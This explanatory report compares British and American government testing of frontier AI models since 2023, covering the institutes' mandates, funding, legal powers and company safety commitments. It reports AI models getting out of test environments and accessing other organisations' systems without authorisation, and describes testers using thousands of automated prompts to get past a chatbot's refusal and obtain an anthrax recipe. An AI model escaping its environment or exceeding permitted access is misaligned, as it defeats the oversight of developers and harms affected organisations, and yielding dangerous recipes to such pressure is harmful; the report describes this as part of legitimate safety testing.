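# UK and US testing of frontier AI since the 2023 summit: convergence and divergence

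## What the two governments set up in 2023, and how to judge convergence

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a small government body that tests the most capable AI models, often before their public release. Both bodies date from November 2023. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute. The American one is part of the Commerce Department and has had three names, most recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither body can compel a company to hand over a model or forbid a release. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to work towards a common approach to testing. Whether they have converged since then depends a good deal on what counts as convergence.

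### What a test of a frontier model involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks (UKAuthority, *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute*, 2023). This makes it hard to test, because a system that drafts letters may also be able to write attack code or explain a step in making a toxin, and its developer may not know in advance how well it can do these things.

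Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its developer releases it, when a bad result can still change the product. The timing matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, because nobody can recall those parameters afterwards. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who announced the British institute, wanted tests both before and after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

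The institute's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that first ran it. Officials there planned to examine four things:

- how much a model could help someone who wants to do harm, for instance with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons;
- its effects on society, such as bias and manipulation;
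- the security of the system and the strength of its safeguards, meaning the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission.

Testers measuring what a model can do would rather have its safeguards off, because refusals hide its abilities, but testers of the safeguards need them on, in the form that customers will encounter.

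Red teaming is the attempt to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in 2026 describes how four AISI experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The testers pass such findings to the developers, who try to fix the weakness and report back. The newspaper withheld the name of the chatbot in the anthrax case, so outsiders cannot repeat the attack, and the account does not show whether the recipe would have worked.

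Elicitation is the term that causes the most trouble in comparisons. It means the prompting, tools and computing budget a tester uses to draw out a model's full ability. Two competent teams can test the same model and get different scores because one allowed more attempts or supplied better tools. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did too little to draw it out. DSIT's 2023 research list already included this problem as the "evaluation-capability gap", where evaluators underestimate a system.

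### Why governments wanted their own tests

Most evaluations of the leading models in 2023 took place inside the companies that made them. DSIT objected that this work followed no common standard of quality and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Sunak made a similar point in the New York Times interview, saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

That argument supports independent testing, but not necessarily by a government, since a private auditor could also be independent. DSIT argued that governments were needed because a proper test for help with biological weapons or state-level hacking draws on very sensitive knowledge that only they hold. Officials also thought that ministers could not write sensible rules for a technology they did not understand.

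The argument from secrecy has a weakness, because an outsider who could not check a company's tests cannot fully check a secret government test either. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Indian Express. DSIT warned that the tests might miss the limits of a model's capabilities, and said that the institute would neither declare any system "safe" nor take responsibility for release decisions. It hoped for better-informed decisions and early warning of the worst risks.

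### From the summit to the two institutes

Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. According to a progress report by the AI Safety Institute, twenty-eight countries agreed that AI "poses significant risks" and signed the Bletchley Declaration, with the US, China and the EU among the signatories. The summit also produced an understanding on state-led testing of new models.

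Britain already had a team at work before the summit, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government launched in April 2023 and later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The technology investor Ian Hogarth led it, and its demonstrations opened the summit. Sunak announced the new institute on 26 October, according to a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). On 2 November the government launched it as the permanent form of the Taskforce, with Hogarth as chair. According to the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the team was built over the previous four months.

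The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following an executive order by President Biden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). NIST's best-known earlier work on AI was the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI systems. The new institute began by bringing people together. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, recalls a public workshop that month at which NIST proposed working groups and took comments from civil society, and the institute went on to form partnerships with more than 200 companies, universities and other bodies. The British started with a team of evaluators and the Americans with a standards agency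 that had many partners, which may explain some of the later differences in how they work.

Both institutes have since changed their names, and both dropped the word "safety".

| Date | United Kingdom | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce, later Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute (still AISI) | |
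| 3 June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| By 12 October 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

Kyle (2025) announced the British name change at the Munich Security Conference. The technology secretary wrote to a Commons committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks to security. The latest American name follows President Trump's decision in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

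### Legal powers and place in government

DSIT stated in 2023 that AISI "is not a regulator", and that remains true. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, the minister began by saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

The US started with slightly stronger powers. Biden's order legally required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, and Britain had no equivalent requirement. Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The American body now works through "voluntary agreements" with developers, in the words of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The two countries converged on this point because the US gave up its legal requirement.

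Neither institute has a statute of its own, so the government of the day can move or reshape it at will. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that in July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent in October. The US Department of Commerce kept CAISI inside NIST when it renamed the body in 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the story, had no confirmation from the White House or the Commerce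 Department. If the plan goes ahead, both governments will have moved their testers closer to the head of government, though the US would be moving three people rather than a whole institute.

A bill before Congress, H.R. 9363, would write the American body into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026.

### Money and staff

Press figures for AISI's funding differ widely, mostly because they do not state the period they cover. The research budget published by DSIT (2025) allocates the institute £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30, which the department considers enough to maintain current operations. DSIT calls these numbers a guide, and actual spending may differ. The New York Times wrote that £360 million of government money backs the institute. That figure is too large to be an annual budget, and it does not match the official five-year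 total of £306 million either.

The government announced an additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October 2026, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists the same sum among the measures in the Budget. The sum is half of what DSIT had planned for the four years from 2026/27, so it is a large increase however the government spreads it. Neither report gives the period it covers, so the new annual budget is not yet clear.

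In the US, CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. H.R. 9363 would raise this to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure.

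In July 2026, Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The official British allocation of £60 million suggests a larger gap. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, it is about $80 million, or eight times the American budget. By either ratio, the United States spends far less than Britain on testing, even though it has most of the leading developers.

Staff numbers are less certain. DSIT (2026) says in its annual report that AISI has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, while the New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would mean the American body has a few dozen people. That estimate is inferred from a press comparison, so an official headcount could differ.

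Both bodies have trouble hiring because AI companies pay more. AISI pays up to £145,000 a year for roles below its most senior ranks, and many of its staff turned down far larger pay packages at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he hoped to attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase some AISI employees also use.

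### What would count as convergence

Convergence means that two systems become more alike over time. A similarity that already existed in 2023 does not count, and neither does a resemblance in 2026 with no earlier point for comparison.

Practice is identical if both institutes run the same test with the same settings. That is hard to achieve and not obviously desirable, since two teams with the same test also share its blind spots. It is more useful for practice to be compatible, meaning that the tests may differ but each institute can interpret, reproduce and rely on the other's results. Suppose AISI measures hacking ability with its simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours, and the US institute uses a set of shorter exercises. Their practice is compatible if each institute records its prompts, tools and computing budget well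 enough for the other to rerun the test, and if each would act on the other's results.

Cooperation is different from convergence. Governments can sign a memorandum, exchange staff and test a model together without their practices becoming more similar. Their practices can also converge without any contact between them, for example because both governments depend on the goodwill of the same few companies. The April 2024 agreement is evidence of cooperation, but showing convergence requires further evidence.

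A single overall verdict also makes little sense, because the two systems can converge in one respect while diverging in another. The four respects that matter are purpose, access, method and the use of results.

The institutes' purposes converge if the two governments give them mandates to look for the same risks and serve the same public, and diverge if one government adds a task that the other leaves out or would reject. The institutes' names are weak evidence, because two governments can drop the same word for different reasons. Their task lists are better evidence, and how they spend their time is better still.

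Access converges when both institutes get the same models at about the same stage of development, with similar depth (for instance, with safeguards switched off) and on a similar legal basis, rather than one having a legal right to access that the other is given voluntarily. Most of the leading developers are American, so a US government decision can allow or block access for the British testers, while the UK government has much less influence over what the American testers see.

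A reproduced result would be strong evidence that the institutes' methods have converged. One institute would rerun the other's test on the same model and get the same answer within the margin of error. Shared software and a common way of reporting elicitation would be weaker evidence. The methods would have diverged if the institutes reached conflicting findings on the same model and neither could trace the conflict to a difference in set-up. Budgets complicate the comparison, because an institute with an eighth of the other's money may run fewer or shallower tests even if the two agree on how to test.

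The two countries converge in their use of results if similar findings have similar consequences in both, whether that is publication, a repair by the developer, a delayed release or a change in policy. They diverge if one government publishes what the other withholds, or acts on a finding that the other ignores. This is the hardest of the four to observe, because a company that changes a model after a private report has no duty to explain why, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a finding had any effect.

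## What each government said testing was for

In 2023 both governments wanted to find dangerous abilities in new models, but they planned to use the information differently. British ministers wanted to understand the technology before deciding whether to pass laws about it. President Biden wanted reports from the largest developers straight away, and used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require them.

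### Britain: understand first, legislate later

The UK had set out its general policy in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed no new law. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, would apply five shared principles to AI in their own fields. That arrangement suits a diagnostic tool or a credit-scoring system better than a frontier model, which has many uses and so no obvious regulator.

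AISI was partly a way for ministers to put off legislation without ignoring the risks, and it would give them evidence if they later changed their minds. DSIT gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. According to Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to extreme but very unlikely risks.

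### The Biden order and its reporting duty

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, opens with an even longer list of risks: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. The order runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register. Much of it assigns work to departments that deal with matters such as civil rights, employment and health, and frontier models are only one of its subjects.

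Section 4.2, the part of the order that matters most for testing, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry for national defence and collect information from it. Biden told the Commerce Department to use the Act to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order's three examples were that a model could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception.

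Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the trained parameters from theft, the results of their red teaming, and the steps they had taken in response to those results. Officials needed to identify the companies before anyone knew what a new model could do, so they set a provisional threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. Training computation is commonly estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with one trillion parameters crosses the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, had a much lower threshold of 10^23.

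The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of how dangerous it is. It is convenient because developers can calculate it before training starts, but better training methods let later models become more capable with less computation, so over time a fixed threshold excludes more of the models it should cover. The order allowed the Commerce Department to revise the threshold for this reason.

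The US reporting duty did not require companies to hand over models or wait for permission to release them. The test results that officials received came from the companies' own tests, the kind of self-assessment Sunak had complained about. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump returned to office.

### Revocation, and two refusals in Paris

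Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of the relevant part of the US legal code, traces the revocation to section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden-era measures. A second order three days later directed three senior White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and called for an action plan on AI (Federal Register, 2025). Neither order abolished the US AI Safety Institute, but the review left its future uncertain.

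In February the governments from the Bletchley summit met again in Paris for the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign, and many observers took this as a sign that Britain was following the United States.

Britain and the US gave different reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but found too little practical detail on global governance and not enough on the harder questions of national security. The US gave less of a formal explanation, so the best guide to its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. Britain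 wanted more from international work on AI risk, at least on security, while the US was mainly worried that there would be too much of it. Downing Street denied that it was copying the Americans. Wanting to please them may still have played a part, but the refusals alone are poor evidence that the two policies had converged.

### Were the two changes of name the same move?

Three days after the 2025 Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle announced that AISI would replace "Safety" in its name with "Security". The US government dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name less than four months later. It is only partly true that both governments gave up on a broad idea of AI safety and kept only national security.

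Kyle presented the British change as mostly a change of name. In a written statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), he said that the new name reflected priorities that the team had "always focused on". He listed them for the Commons science committee: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also told the press that it had focused on security from the start, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

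That account leaves out that the institute's 2023 remit included bias and misinformation. The UK government's press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. So the mandate did change in limited ways, even if most of the technical work continued.

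TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* correctly reported that the institute had dropped the wider social questions, but "cybersecurity" is too narrow a word for what remained. The institute still worked on biological and chemical weapons. Its 2025 research agenda also still included both loss of control and AI's influence on people's beliefs and behaviour, and the latter is hard to call a security topic in the ordinary sense.

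The US justified its change differently. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its title. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is a weak criticism of the old institute, because its guidance was voluntary and it could not regulate anyone. It makes more sense as a criticism of the Biden administration's AI policy in general.

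Lutnick still wanted CAISI to test models. He said it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Lutnick's statement also gave it several tasks that have no British counterpart. CAISI was to assess the abilities and adoption of rival countries' models, look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in them, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

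The two sets of changes look like this side by side:

| | AISI, from February 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, influence on people | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Dropped or left out | Bias; freedom of speech ruled out as a focus | Discrimination, bias and disinformation; escape from human control no longer among the named examples |
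| Added | A criminal misuse team, covering crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse | Assessment of foreign models, tracking of international competition, resistance to foreign regulation |

The "dropped" row somewhat exaggerates the American change. Biden addressed his instructions on discrimination and jobs to the whole federal government, and the US AI Safety Institute at NIST was never the main body responsible for them. The institute had also set up a national security testing group with other agencies in November 2024, while Biden was still president. Lutnick gave his three risks as examples, and his statement did not forbid work on others, such as escape from human control.

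American observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) argued that the US had moved from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The advocacy group was right that the core tests continued, since weapons and hacking were in Biden's order and stayed in Lutnick's list. But the purpose of the work did change as Carvao described, because a body that must also track foreign competitors and fend off foreign regulators serves national industry as well as the public.

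The two governments also gave opposite accounts of how safety relates to growth. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised an economic boom, but said that none of it was possible without mitigating the risks. Lutnick treated much of what earlier officials had done in the name of safety as an obstacle to growth. Both institutes came to focus on weapons and cyber risks, but their reasons for testing and their additional duties diverged. The shared focus is convergence, or at least the removal of some earlier differences.

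### What the AI Action Plan wanted from tests

The plan Trump had ordered in January appeared on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its main concern was winning the AI race, but it was more supportive of testing than Lutnick's language might have suggested. It presented evaluation partly as a way to help business, on the theory that companies in regulated industries will adopt AI faster if they can measure how reliable it is. It also called for NIST and CAISI to publish guidance so that federal agencies could run their own evaluations.

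The plan called for the US government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks from frontier models, with CAISI working alongside the developers. It also proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI's help, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on methods for keeping AI systems under control. Loss of control therefore remained part of US research policy, although Lutnick had not mentioned it among CAISI's main risks.

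The plan differed most from British practice in its treatment of speech. It directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The July plan thus made a version of freedom of speech something to test for, after the British government had said in February that its institute would not focus on the subject. AISI would have little reason to reproduce a result on Chinese censorship, even if the measurement were sound.

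### Super Intelligence and global principles

Lutnick listed cyber risk first among his examples in 2025, and it became a higher priority for the US in 2026, the year of Trump's June order on early access to new models. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes Trump's policy as moving from "clearing barriers" in January 2025 to "frontier security" in 2026. It also describes America as being in a race for super intelligence that it intends to win, so security became more prominent within a policy of competition.

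Trump made the new vocabulary official on 29 September with an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The newspaper linked the change to the technology's poor public image and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. Trump himself said that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general page on the subject *Super intelligence* (2017), though the page still describes ordinary work on testing, guidelines and standards.

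The order does not change what the American institute tests. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That could change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. In the meantime, the two countries' documents are harder to compare, because a US agency may now use "superintelligence" for something as simple as a spam filter, while researchers use it for a hypothetical system that surpasses humans in every field.

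The disagreement over global rules is more substantial. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reported that on 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. But the same report says Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the US should keep the ability to intervene, though it could not afford to fall behind. Trump had also said earlier that the Justice Department could monitor AI if necessary.

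Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, spoke to the same assembly a few hours later. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). These would cover transparency and access to models, and Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* adds that he hoped to persuade technology companies as well as governments to accept them. He planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to pursue this.

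A week later, on the day Trump signed the Super Intelligence order, technology executives signed a separate, voluntary White House Accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work. According to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*, its purpose is to keep America dominant in the field, though its duties also include dealing with consumers, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure.

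Burnham went further on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, which he wants the G20 to adopt as a "Manchester Compact":

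- people can direct AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham's warning differed sharply from Kyle's attack on "doomsayers" in Munich, even though the same party was in government. Burnham drew on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before. He called the present a dangerous tipping point, a stronger claim than the institute made. The institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), and warned that AI's abilities could outpace human oversight on the current course. Loss of control had been on the institute's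 list since 2023, so the main change in 2026 was the weight the prime minister gave it.

Burnham also gave the institute a diplomatic job. It is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries. AISI's mission had already moved in this direction, since its page on the government website describes equipping "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks. This work could conflict with the American institute's 2025 mandate, which includes resisting foreign rules that burden American companies, because most of the companies Burnham wants to cover are American. Technical standards for running a test need not become regulation, so the US could accept the standards and still refuse regulation. But Trump has not shown much interest in that distinction. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world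 is at an AI tipping point* (2026) cites Trump's September post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

### The missing British bill

Britain has been less successful at turning its concern into law at home. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the promise. In early 2025 a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website still said that the government would deliver "highly targeted legislation", building on the companies' voluntary commitments and strengthening AISI's role. The wording on AISI's role leaves open whether the institute would gain a right to test models. By July 2025 ministers were again stressing the role of existing regulators, much as the 2023 white paper had.

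The UK's position was hardly firmer in autumn 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and even on which risks they should address. A few days later ministers announced an AI security package that offered much less than the manifesto had promised. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) summarised it as "tweaks to legislation", new incident response arrangements, and other measures.

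Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI improves, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026). Press accounts of his November evidence mention a new cabinet committee that he will chair and the planned international compact, but no frontier AI bill. If he eventually passes one, the UK and US will have swapped their 2023 positions.

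## What the companies promised each government

Neither country has a national law requiring developers to test their frontier models, so for most of the period since 2023 the companies' own promises have been the closest thing to national rules. Five documents set out those promises and the expectations around them. Two came from the White House and three from the British government, one of them jointly with South Korea.

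### Eight commitments to the White House

On 21 July 2023, before either institute existed, President Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments. In the first, which is the most important for testing, the companies promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team every major public release. They would pay particular attention to five areas: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to publish a report on each significant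 new model, covering its limitations, the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.

Most of the companies already did red teaming internally, but all of them now also agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release, as KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

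The companies did not promise to give any government access to their models either. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that companies under Biden had agreed to share details with the Commerce Department's new testing body. That cannot describe the July text, which predates the body by more than three months and refers only to engaging with governments "as appropriate".

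The commitments are also limited to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models at that frontier. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every leading model released since. If it moves with the industry, a company can release the second-best model in the world without having to test it under the commitments. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text for a second round of signatories, instead compares a new model with the most advanced one from the same company. This covers smaller developers whose best model is well behind the leaders, but not a new model slightly weaker than its maker's flagship.

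The companies intended both versions to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, called them "a bridge to where we need to go". No such federal regulation has followed, so the commitments still apply by their own wording.

### Britain's menu and the Bletchley statement

Before the November summit, the British technology secretary asked several leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas (UK government, 2023). The companies released their policies on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, which is typical, arranges its answers under the government's nine headings.

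On the same day, ministers published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government's own account of good practice in those areas. Many leading companies had already committed in July to six of its nine processes, so Britain started from much the same list as the White House. Officials added misuse monitoring, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which departed most from the American text.

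Under responsible capability scaling, a company decides in advance which test results would show an unacceptable risk and which protective measures it would need at each level of risk. It also prepares to pause training or restrict access if a model reaches a level before the measures are ready. Officials wanted the thresholds to be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They also suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a company would notice a problem before a model crossed the main threshold. The company would tell the government when a model met a threshold, and again before release, once it had assessed the remaining risk.

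The document was also much more detailed than the July commitments about outside testers. It said they should have:

- enough time, with more of it for riskier or more complex models;
- a secure way to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further for a particular purpose;
- versions of the model without its safeguards;
- the ability to study the whole product, including filters and other added software;
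- permission to share their results, with limits for commercial secrets and dangerous information.

A government testing team would want nearly everything on this list, but companies did not promise any of it by answering the British request. The government called the document a potential menu and said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". A company could satisfy the technology secretary by describing what it already did.

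The summit produced something closer to an agreement on government testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the British chair on 2 November, lists as participants the European Union, ten countries not including China, and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately.

The participants agreed that external tests should take place before and after deployment. Governments recognised that they had an increasing role in seeing that models "developed within their countries" were tested this way, and planned to share the results with other countries where the models would be deployed, if they could do so safely. Convergence was an explicit aim from the start, as governments also planned to work towards shared testing methods and, in time, shared standards.

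The wording about where a model was developed gave the US government the leading role for most frontier models, though the statement preserved governments' right to protect their own citizens wherever a model was in use. The companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, but the statement did not specify when or in what form they would provide a model. The two institutes later had to negotiate these terms with individual developers.

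### Thresholds at Seoul

The next summit took place in South Korea in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including all seven companies from July 2023 and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. It also records organisations that joined later, up to February 2025.

The signatories reaffirmed all eight of the White House commitments in very similar words. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set out, with examples, the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It had to explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. The companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep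 its risks below the thresholds.

This turned the main item on Britain's list into a promise, and it was the first time the companies had agreed as a group that a bad result should stop a model. Each company would still choose its own thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them. Governments could contribute to both steps "as appropriate", and the companies said they would share more detailed information with trusted bodies than they could publish.

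Britain helped obtain these promises, but they gave it no special role. The text defines a company's "home government" as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For an American developer, Britain's AISI fits best under "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", which leaves the choice to the US government.

In Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Common thresholds would have made the companies' frameworks much easier to compare, because each company's limit could otherwise mean something different.

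### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, a new set of company promises, on 29 September 2026. All of the companies except Nvidia had also signed at Seoul in May 2024. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

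The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, as well as unintended hacking by the model itself.
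2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

An auditor under the third layer might never test a model. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", which could mean testing which attacks on the model succeed, or only confirming that the company ran its planned tests on time. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document leaves out the auditor's qualifications, the standard of independence, the testing method and any duty to publish the findings. The document also does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

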